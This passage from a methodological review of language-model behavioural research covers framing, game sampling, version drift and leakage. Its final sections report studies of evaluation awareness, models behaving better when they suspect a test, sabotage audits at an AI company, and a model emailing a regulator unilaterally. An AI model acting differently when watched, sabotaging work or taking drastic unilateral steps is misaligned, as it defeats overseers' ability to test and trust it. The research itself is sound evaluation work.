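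*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) keeps the payoffs fixed and compares a story about friends sharing with one about business. The friendly story raised cooperation by 31 percentage points, though this figure was recalculated from rates reconstructed from earlier work. Making the story less realistic also affects the result. When *GT-HarmBench* added numerical payoffs to its scenarios for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the models made the choice that game theory predicts for self-interested players 7.7 percentage points more often, and the choice that was best for everyone 10.6 percentage points less often. A bare table of points would therefore have exaggerated those models' self-interest.

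Some results are less fragile. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, and this largely held when they changed the option labels, the order of the options, the units and the cover story.

Changing the stakes differs from changing the units, because people have good reason to treat 20 rupees differently from 20,000. In a well-known experiment in north-east India, people offered smaller shares in the ultimatum game as the sum grew. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models much the same instructions, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and 150 answers per condition. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered as the stakes rose. DeepSeek-R1 offered about the same tiny share at every sum above 20 rupees, and the other eight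 models' shares rose and fell with no consistent trend. A study that used only one sum could therefore have found almost any of these models more or less generous, depending on the sum.

The models' generosity also differed between the two games. A proposer who fears rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, where nobody can reject. Five models offered more in the ultimatum game, but the other five offered more in the dictator game, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure of strategic reasoning. The instructions complicate this interpretation because they include the statement that the lowest offer will earn the proposer the most money (in the ultimatum game, provided that the responder accepts any positive sum). A model may make a low offer because it calculated the payoff or because it took the statement as advice.

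### Games as a sample

If results vary this much between games, the games are a sample just as human volunteers are, and a small one gives an imprecise average. Suppose researchers run $G$ games $n$ times each. Let $\sigma_{\text{game}}$ be the standard deviation of the model's true cooperation rate from one game to another, and $\sigma_{\text{play}}$ the standard deviation of single plays of the same game. The variance of the overall average is

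$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{game}}}{G} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{play}}}{Gn}$$

More plays of the same games shrink only the second term. Suppose the rate varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.25, an invented but plausible figure. With three games, the standard error (the square root of the variance) cannot fall below $0.25/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.14, however many times the model plays. With 38 games, the minimum is about 0.04. Using more games also doesn't require many plays. Single yes-or-no choices have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so playing 38 games ten times each gives a standard error of about 0.05 from 380 plays, while 30,000 plays of three games leave it at 0.14.

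The formula assumes that the games are independent draws, and canonical games rarely are. Affonso's cooperation rate covers ten games, but four are prisoner's dilemmas with slightly different payoffs and three are public goods games with different multipliers. At the extreme, if a model behaves identically in every version of a game, the ten games are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and the floor is 0.13. An average over all 38 games would be precise but hard to interpret, because it would mix bids, guesses and offers with cooperation.

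Researchers choose canonical games because they are well known and have clear theoretical predictions, so these games are not a random sample of the situations in which people or AI agents deal with each other. Affonso picked games to represent the standard experiments of economics and made sure that every category included at least one with a known equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Real dealings seldom have a known equilibrium. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists studies that compare models with people in strategic games and finds several on bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma, but none on all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. Lobbying and patent races partly resemble these auctions. Canonical games are also prone to contamination because, as Teo notes, textbooks and other training text contain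 their solutions.

A standard error computed from canonical games therefore measures uncertainty about "games of the kind economists like to study", not about purchasing or diplomacy. Generalising from those games to such settings can mislead in either direction. The survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describes models that struggle to find the best move in simple two-by-two games but play competently in richer games of negotiation and deception, where they can reason from the text instead of calculating.

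### Three ways to choose games

Researchers can try to cover a whole class of games. *TMGBench* (2024) includes all 144 types of game in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the names of either player's options leaves the game unchanged, so each type appears four times among the 576. A study that runs all 144 types has no sampling error from its choice of types, but it gives equal weight to types that may be common in life and types that may never occur. It also records only the order of the payoffs, so every prisoner's dilemma counts as one type, however large the temptation to defect. The set excludes games that need more than two options, such as bargaining over a sum.

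Generating games by a rule allows more variety. Manning and Horton drew their 1,500 test games at random from a defined population, so they could generalise to that population with a known margin of error. If the results varied between games as much as in the invented example, 1,500 games would give a standard error below 0.01. This precision applies only to the population defined by the researchers' own rule. Robinson and Burden's method also generates stories, which makes memorised answers less likely, but someone has to check that each story still contains the intended game.

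The third approach starts from the intended use. To test the claim about AI agents that haggle with suppliers, researchers would collect records of such negotiations, note how often they involve several issues, a deadline or a hidden reserve price, and build test cases in the same proportions. This applies Brunswik's representative design to games. Only this approach produces an average result that a buyer of such an agent can interpret directly. It also takes the most work. A realistic negotiation has no agreed right answer, and any one move can have many causes.

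### What simple games do well

That last difficulty is the main argument for simple games. Han and colleagues point out that most experimental changes, such as a new story or persona, come with no exact prediction, so researchers can always argue about whether a shift in behaviour was reasonable. When the payoffs are multiplied, the predicted change in behaviour is exactly zero, and only a formal game can provide such a prediction. Any clear departure from it reveals something about the player, even if the cause remains open. This argument applies Mook's defence of artificial experiments to machines, and it is sound as long as researchers also check that the models understood the rules.

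Akata and colleagues show how a simple game can narrow down the explanation for a model's behaviour. GPT-4 might have kept defecting after its partner defected because it predicted further defections. They told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 coordinated better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Such checks would be far harder in a realistic negotiation, because the partner's moves, the price and the tone of the messages would all change together.

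These experiments don't show how often a purchasing agent will meet a partner who takes turns conceding, or whether the agent will then hold out for its preferred terms. But they give researchers a specific behaviour to look for and a one-line change to the prompt that might correct it.

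## Does a finding survive a change of model version?

Akata and colleagues ran those checks on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so anyone who applies the one-line correction to a current model is assuming that the two models behave alike. Affonso's results give little reason to assume this, because cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next but rose among Google's. Behaviour can also change without a new generation. Four things can change between a study and its repetition, and they cause different problems.

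| What happened | Effect on a replication | Effect on a study still collecting data |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers varied from run to run | Results differ by chance | More noise |
| The company released a new named version | The replication tests a different subject | None, if the old version stays available and the researchers keep requesting it |
| The company changed the system but not its name | Researchers wrongly believe they are testing the same subject | Two systems end up in one dataset |
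| The company withdrew the model | Nobody can run the study again | The remaining data must come from another model |

Version drift covers both new named versions and unannounced changes. An unannounced change can do the most damage to a study in progress, because nobody knows to look for it. Suppose researchers test whether a model gives more often after a businesslike story than after a friendly one, when in fact the story makes no difference. They run all the friendly prompts in the first week, when the model gives 60 per cent of the time, and all the businesslike prompts in the second, after an unannounced change has raised the rate to 93 per cent. They will wrongly conclude that a businesslike story raises giving by 33 points. If they had mixed the prompts in random order over both weeks, each story would have averaged about 76.5 per cent. The comparison would then correctly show no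 difference between the stories, although 76.5 per cent would not be the giving rate of the model either before or after the change.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurements of version drift come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compares the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

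The first version of the paper had used only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A model that calls every number prime gets full marks on such a test, and one that calls every number composite gets none. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", that the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and that neither was good at the task.

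The 84 per cent comes from the revised paper, which added 500 composite numbers. That score is too high for a model that always guesses "prime", but it is weak evidence of skill, because checking only the last digit would also have scored about 84 per cent. The composites came from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67 per cent of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's worked answers and found most of the steps sound. The change in answer length was clearer. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

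The fall in working programs came from formatting. The June version put marks around its code to make it display neatly in a chat window, and the testing site could not run code with those marks in it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed on 70 per cent of the problems and the March version on 52 per cent. Formatting also contributed to an apparent gain on a question-answering task, where GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. The March version had not used the answer format that the surrounding software expected.

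In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability, but that it now needed slightly different prompts to show what it could do. This is a strong objection to reading the scores as measures of ability, but it matters less for a study of behaviour, because the behaviour did change. Software that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program stopped working. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of the questions in an opinion survey in March but 22.1 per cent in June, so a study of its political views would have lost most of its data. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but still objected that nobody could build dependable software on a system that changed without documentation (Willison, 2023).

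### Telling drift from chance

Before researchers attribute a change in answers to a new version, they need to know how much the old version's answers vary when the same test is repeated. In the opinion survey by Chen and colleagues, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 per cent of answers changed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the difference between versions.

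Some disagreement is unavoidable when software draws a model's answers at random. If a model answers "yes" to a question with probability $p$, two independent runs agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is about 85 per cent when $p$ is 0.92. A repeat that changes 15 per cent of the answers is thus no sign of drift in such a model. Huang found almost exactly this rate when repeating identical prompts to GPT-5.6-Luna after 3 to 14 days, with 85.6 per cent of answers the same. Luna's average stance on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 repeated 97.5 and 98.8 per cent of their answers after four and two weeks. A study based on averages can therefore replicate well even if single answers do not. The task matters too. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, had GPT-4 classify newspaper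 articles about protests, and its repeated answers were more consistent on simple questions than on complex ones.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose counting a replication as successful if it produces the same distribution of results, even if individual outputs differ. The original researchers would run their study several times and report the centre and spread of the results, and a later team would compare its distribution with theirs. Agreement would show that the result is reliable, but the result could still be invalid.

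*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts with a null test, which puts two samples from one unchanged model through the whole procedure, including the AI judge that scores the answers. The two samples' results should differ only by noise. Kaplan then trains copies of the model on known proportions of harmful advice to measure the smallest change the procedure can detect. Researchers who find "no drift" can then report how large a change they might have missed.

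### Drift under an unchanged name

Kaplan describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, report a faster change in a donation game, where a model can give up one credit so that its partner receives three. When their main model had no information about its partner, its rate of giving rose from about 60 to 93 per cent within days, although the model's name did not change. The main contrasts persisted. The model gave less after reading that its current partner had earlier refused to give, while the same report about someone else had no detectable effect. But a strong response to reports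 containing a percentage appeared in one version and not in another.

The cause of the jump is uncertain. Wu and Xiao list the main model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 July and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13 July, but they did not log which model the provider served in the earliest runs. If one rate was measured before the switch and the other after it, the change was between named versions. Sampling error may also have contributed. Most conditions had 24 decisions, and 14 gifts out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39 to 76 per cent.

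Huang's evidence is firmer on this point. In June and August 2026, Huang put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 768 matched trials, using the same identifier and client software. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier.

| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Yes-or-no bias, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
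| Trials in which the model reasoned, at low effort | 59% | 0% |

The order effect roughly halved while the yes-or-no bias stayed the same to three decimal places, so a researcher who tracked only the bias would have concluded that nothing had changed. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the estimate comes from 11 groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found falls of 41 to 48 per cent. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. When Huang requested maximum effort in August, the amount of reasoning rose back to about 80 per cent of its June level, but the model now reasoned in every trial, so this was a new condition rather than a replication of the old one. Huang could not identify the cause of these changes and found no announcement of them.

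### Why fixed weights can behave differently

A model's weights determine only the probability of each possible next token after a given text. People who use a hosted model do not control all of that text, or how the hosting company's software uses the probabilities.

Anthropic's documentation mentions three parts of its serving software that can change while the weights stay fixed: the system that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It describes the resulting differences as minor. A stricter classifier, for example, could explain the new refusals in Huang's study, but it would not explain why the order effect halved.

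Whether the model reasons before answering can matter as much as the weights. Wu and Xiao tested a DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode on and off. When told that its partner had refused to give, it chose to give 0 times out of 24 with reasoning on and 24 times out of 24 with reasoning off. Reasoning can also conceal a change in the weights. Kaplan trained copies of a small Qwen model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, their answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, their behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often companies' updates have such effects, but it is a good reason to test a model in both modes.

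Hidden text that a program adds to a question can also change a result. Huang intercepted what companies' command-line programs send to their models. By default, Claude's program surrounded each question with 17,766 characters of instructions for a software engineer and descriptions of 30 tools. The most minimal setting still added some text, and a later release changed part of what the program sent. Wu and Xiao reached their main model through such a program, so an update to the program could also have changed the giving rate.

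Finally, computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on its hardware or on how many requests it is processing together. Even at temperature 0, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, add that results can depend on software versions and on quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Companies rarely disclose their software versions or their use of quantisation.

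### The case for open-weight models, and its cost

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling argued for such models in 2024. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, that team had language models label the same texts repeatedly over several months, and the labels varied enough to affect the statistical results that depended on them. An open-weight Llama model on the team's own computers varied less than human coders did, while the other models varied more. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that part of the comparison was uneven because it compared several models with a single pool of crowd workers, and different pools might also disagree. But they agree about open weights and want open-weight models to be central to social science research.

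Michaelov and colleagues argue that whether researchers can use a closed model depends on their purpose. One recorded case from a closed model is enough to show that something can happen. Researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms cannot use a closed one. Those who want to describe a model's behaviour or compare models could use closed models if companies let users select an exact version, kept it available for a reasonable time and gave credible assurances that it had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all this. OpenAI has already withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues tested.

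Open weights guarantee a fixed subject only if researchers keep a copy and run it themselves with the same settings and software. If they use the same weights on another company's servers, many of the unknowns return.

The larger drawback of open-weight models is their limited relevance to closed products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which hundreds of millions of people use. A repeatable result about a downloaded model is weak evidence of how ChatGPT will treat its users. Michaelov and colleagues regard hidden prompts and filters as obstacles because they want to draw conclusions about the language model inside the product. For a claim about how the product behaves in ordinary use, those components are part of what is being studied. An open-weight model is therefore the better choice for testing a theory, while a forecast about a product requires dated tests of that product. A study can also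 use both. If the downloaded model's results stay constant while the product's change, the researchers can rule out their own prompts and scoring code as the cause.

### Studying a subject that changes

Wu and Xiao identify the model and give the date for every rate they report, so readers can at least judge how old a figure is. Researchers can also repeat a fixed set of anchor questions throughout a study to detect drift. Huang recommends repeating some of the original trials before combining data from different periods, and reporting any change alongside the combined result.

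Anchor questions need enough answers to be informative. If a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, then to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of size $d$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent answers on each date. For a rate near 50 per cent, that means roughly 390 answers to detect a shift of 10 points and 1,570 to detect one of 5 points. With 24 answers, a study can reliably detect only shifts of about 40 points. The anchors should also cover several kinds of behaviour, because one may change while another stays the same, as in Huang's trials.

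A finding that holds in several versions is more likely to hold in the next one. The contrast between reports about the current partner and reports about someone else appeared in five of the six model configurations that Wu and Xiao tested. But versions from one company share much of their training, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement across companies.

Wu and Xiao also suggest relying more on the direction of an effect than on absolute levels. A simple model shows why this can work. Let $p$ be the chance that a model gives, and let $x$ be 1 if the prompt includes a bad report about the partner and 0 if it does not. Then

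$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_t + bx$$

where $a_t$ is the model's general inclination to give at time $t$ and $b$ is the effect of the report. If drift changes only $a_t$, the report keeps pushing in the same direction. With $b = -2$, it lowers a giving rate of 60 per cent to 17, and a rate of 93 per cent to 64. The direction is the same, but the size of the fall has shrunk from 43 points to 29.

Drift can also change $b$. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the prime-number task by 24.4 points in March 2023 but by only 0.1 in June. Even a claim about direction therefore needs testing on more than one version. Some decisions also depend on the level. A company choosing a negotiating agent needs to know how often the agent will concede, not just that a friendly message makes a concession more likely. The company will have to remeasure that rate regularly, even if the agent's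 name has not changed.

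## What happens when the model recognises the experiment?

Fixing the version of a model does not stop it from recognising an experiment. If it recognises the experiment on every run and adjusts its answers, the results will be repeatable but a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Psychologists have the same problem with human volunteers, who may guess what an experimenter hopes to find and behave accordingly, often without meaning to. The psychiatrist Martin Orne studied demand characteristics, the cues that prompt such guesses. In 1959 he reported an effect that appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis, according to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations run with language models. If nobody had asked those subjects what they thought the study was about, researchers would have attributed the effect to the treatment alone.

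A language model can recognise an experiment in two ways. The experiment may be in its training data, as the ultimatum game and its usual results are for many models. Or the model may infer that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. It may do so even in a situation its training data never described, because a temptation looks too convenient or an email too neat. The first kind of recognition can occur without the second, as when a student's homework question about the ultimatum game brings back the textbook answer without suggesting a test.

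Neither kind of recognition has to change what the model does. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Evidence that a model recognised a test therefore does not by itself show that the result is invalid. Orne linked what subjects had guessed to how they behaved, which many studies of machines have not done.

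### An audit of simulated societies

*The PIMMUR Principles* covers 576 studies, from 350 papers, in which language models interact in groups, for example by spreading rumours, trading or making friends. The auditors judged each study against six principles, whose initials form the name. The principles are meant for studies that draw conclusions about human society, not for research on how groups of AI agents behave in their own right.

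| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ, for example in background or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher made up | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
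| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six models can name the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, not just with a theory | 36.1% |

The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. To test unawareness, the auditors showed six frontier models the instructions from each study and asked what the study was about and what it expected to find. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. They did best on classic games, recognising about 95 per cent of the bargaining experiments and 91 per cent of the public goods games. They recognised only 8 per cent of the crowd-movement simulations.

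Earlier models scored 50.8 per cent in a pilot study of 39 papers. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies as well as different models. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the simulation papers.

The audit found that 91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one principle and only 14 met all six. Some of these verdicts are uncertain. When the same six models judged whether each prompt steered its agents, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared 28 per cent of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash cleared 73 per cent. A study that breaks a principle can still have a correct result, so the auditors reran five published simulations with the flaws repaired to see how much the flaws mattered.

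| Simulation | Main repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents believing the news fell from 56 to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 61 to 34% |
| Message passed down a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The meaning drifted faster |
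| Following the majority | Agents heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a count | The odds of switching answers fell by about a third |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents talked to each other instead of reading how many friends each had | No clear change |

The auditors say that reported effects often vanish or reverse, though "often shrink" would fit most of the figures better. They picked simulations that broke the rule on control or the rule on awareness, so the five are not a representative sample.

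Only some of the changes relate to recognition. The fake news and message experiments included instructions on how agents should behave, and the agents followed them. That problem could affect any model, including one with no knowledge of the experiments.

The experiment on friends and enemies offers the best evidence that agents' knowledge of a theory affected the results. It tested psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that groups of three tend towards balanced patterns, such as three friends, or two friends with a common enemy. In the original version, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning before choosing. When the auditors tested the repairs separately, the share of balanced groups was 26 percentage points lower with the theory hidden, but barely changed when they only added conversation.

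But hiding the theory also meant hiding who was friends with whom, and agents can't deliberately balance a group without that information. The original 61 per cent is also about what chance would produce if friendship and enmity are always mutual. The study also counted three mutual enemies as balanced, so five of the eight possible patterns would qualify, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce balance 62.5 per cent of the time.

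By contrast, the friendship network's main result did not seem to depend on recognition, even though the experiment was recognisable. The original prompt broke three principles, including unawareness, but the repaired version still produced a network in which a few agents had far more friends than the rest. The estimates are imprecise because the auditors used 300 agents instead of the original 2,500.

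### Did the models remember the answer?

Researchers have argued this point most fully over an experiment on social conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a "naming game". At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent saw only the results of its own last five rounds, and the prompt mentioned a partner but no wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Flint Ashery and colleagues concluded that conventions can arise spontaneously among AI agents, without a leader or a shared goal.

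Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the behaviour emerged spontaneously, because social scientists have written a great deal about such games and models train on that writing. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what theory the rules resembled, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating the winning choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

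Barrie and Törnberg argue that an agent that reaches a convention through play makes the same choices as one that reproduces what it has read about conventions, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the record of choices. New labels would not help, because the model could still recognise the game's structure. They see few solutions except inventing a truly new game or controlling what goes into the training data. They also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes another match on the same word more likely.

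The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the naming game and does not explain how pairs that have settled on different letters come to agree. On leakage, they point out that a model can recognise a game and still just follow the prompt, though they add that this is hard to test conclusively. When the team asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. The models therefore did not seem to connect the prompt with the population research whose results they were supposedly repeating.

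The advice to repeat a winning choice also cannot produce the result by itself. In a version with only two letters, agents of one model kept their letter after a first-round match 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 per cent of the time. If they always did so, the group would never reach agreement, because whenever a user of M met a user of Q, both would switch and the number of users of each letter would stay the same. The agents must also have been using their memory of earlier rounds, in a way that the models' textbook advice does not cover.

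Flint Ashery and colleagues also found two behaviours that agents reciting a script about reaching agreement and keeping it would not have shown. A small group of agents that always used a different letter could overturn an established convention once the group was large enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents also sometimes abandoned one convention for another without any such minority.

This rules out a crude form of leakage, in which the models simply reproduce the experiment's known result. But models may still have learned from their training data how players adapt to one another, and that would also lead them to give way to a persistent minority. This possibility is a serious objection to any claim that people form conventions in this way, since the models may be repeating the theory they are supposed to test. It matters less if the claim is only that groups of AI agents form conventions,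 because deployed agents are trained on the same kind of text. The original study makes only the claim about AI agents and says that it does not use models as stand-ins for people.

The objection is stronger for games with a famous result. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game in which no letter is the correct choice partly for this reason. They report that in informal trials of the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models gave the published literature as the basis for their choices.

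Human participants can also recognise an experiment. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts. An experimenter can recruit people who have never studied economics, but there is no similar pool of frontier models without that exposure. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical texts, which should contain nothing about experiments devised later. A cheaper check is to present a famous game in its usual form but change the payoffs so that the textbook answer loses. A model that still gives the textbook answer is probably reproducing it from its training data.

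### Does suspecting a test change behaviour?

Safety tests often use invented scenarios with no textbook answer, so evaluation awareness is the greater worry there. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test will understate the risk. How far depends on how often the model is suspicious. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the trials and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in a share $m$ of all trials, its rate in the trials it did not recognise is

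$$u = \frac{m}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves in trials it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the trials, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent implies a rate of 2 per cent when it is unwatched. If it recognises 98 per cent of them, the same measurement implies an unwatched rate of 50 per cent. If it recognises every trial, the test gives no information about unwatched behaviour. These calculations also assume that the unrecognised trials are otherwise like the rest, but they may be the milder ones.

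$a$ is hard to measure. Researchers usually count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models that show why this count can mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0 per cent of cases and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3 per cent. But when testers asked afterwards whether the exchange had been a test, correct detection rose from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Neither figure measures $a$, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and the question itself may put the idea into the model's answer.

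Examining a model's internal activity has not given researchers a reliable way to tell whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages better than chance. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers did contain one. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it judged that it was being tested, which gave them a label to check detectors against. None of the three families of detectors they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

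Models' awareness of being tested is already affecting safety assessments. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Researchers have also tested whether recognising an experiment changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined a bias in which models' own values tilt their answers. When the researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour, the bias fell sharply in almost all the models tested. Believing that it is being tested can therefore change how a model behaves. But the note also implies that someone will judge the model's conduct, so it is itself a demand characteristic. The researchers infer from the size of the effect that, without the note, the models had not been acting as if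 they were being tested.

Other studies adjust a model's internal activity to make it more or less suspicious, and some find that less suspicious models refuse fewer harmful requests. But an intervention that seems to remove suspicion may also remove caution. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified internal units that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote that it was being tested, and held these units at their ordinary level. Mentions of tests almost disappeared, and in the model QwQ-32B refusals fell too. The loss of the written mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall in refusals. About half occurred because the same units also directly promote refusal.

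The rest of the evidence is mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one team found that adding or deleting statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Another found that such edits changed how often models took covert actions. A third raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested, and found that the same change made some models safer and others less safe. Researchers have no general correction they could apply to a test score.

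### Making the scenario more realistic

Another approach is to build tests that models cannot easily tell from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tried this. Models acted as research assistants in simulated jobs at an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research.

A model may pick up signs of an experiment from the task, such as a request to make its own successor more obedient, or from the environment, such as a file system with implausible contents. To separate these cues, the researchers took ordinary programming tasks from their own staff's use of Claude and reran them in the simulator, so that only the environment differed. The best model identified the simulation 62 per cent of the time when shown a real and a simulated record side by side, compared with 50 per cent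 for guessing. The models could tell the difference with the sabotage scenarios, so the remaining cues were probably in the tasks.

Souly and colleagues argue that such cues need not invalidate a test. If real assistants will receive the same odd requests, they will be just as suspicious of them, and the test will still represent their behaviour. This argument holds as long as the requests turn up in real use at a similar rate, so it does not apply to a scenario that occurs only in tests.

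The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. UK AISI later tested newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and again found no unprompted sabotage. Even when models don't recognise a test, a clean record can't rule out rare misbehaviour. After $n$ independent trials with no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95 per cent confidence), which is 1 per cent for 300 trials. Souly and colleagues add that their tests would miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

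More realism does not always make models look better or worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to make audits more realistic. In these audits, one model plays the user and the surrounding software while the target model does the job. The first method had the model playing the user revise each of its moves after criticism from a copy of the target. With these revisions, Sonnet 4.6, as the target, judged the audit more realistic than a record of real use 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2 to 7 per cent. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that the target could not tell the two apart, so the audits remained easy to spot. The second method, used in programming tests, ran the target inside the software that real coding agents use. This also helped,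 and the two methods worked better together.

Scores for worrying behaviour were higher in the realistic audits than in the cruder ones for three of the four target models, and lower for GPT-5.5. In the cruder audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could reach nobody inside the company. The realistic versions usually included someone to talk to, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with them. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt requests for harm but more often went along when the harm was part of routine work. The audits had also strayed from their original scripts, especially for GPT-5.5, so some of the change in scores reflects different situations.

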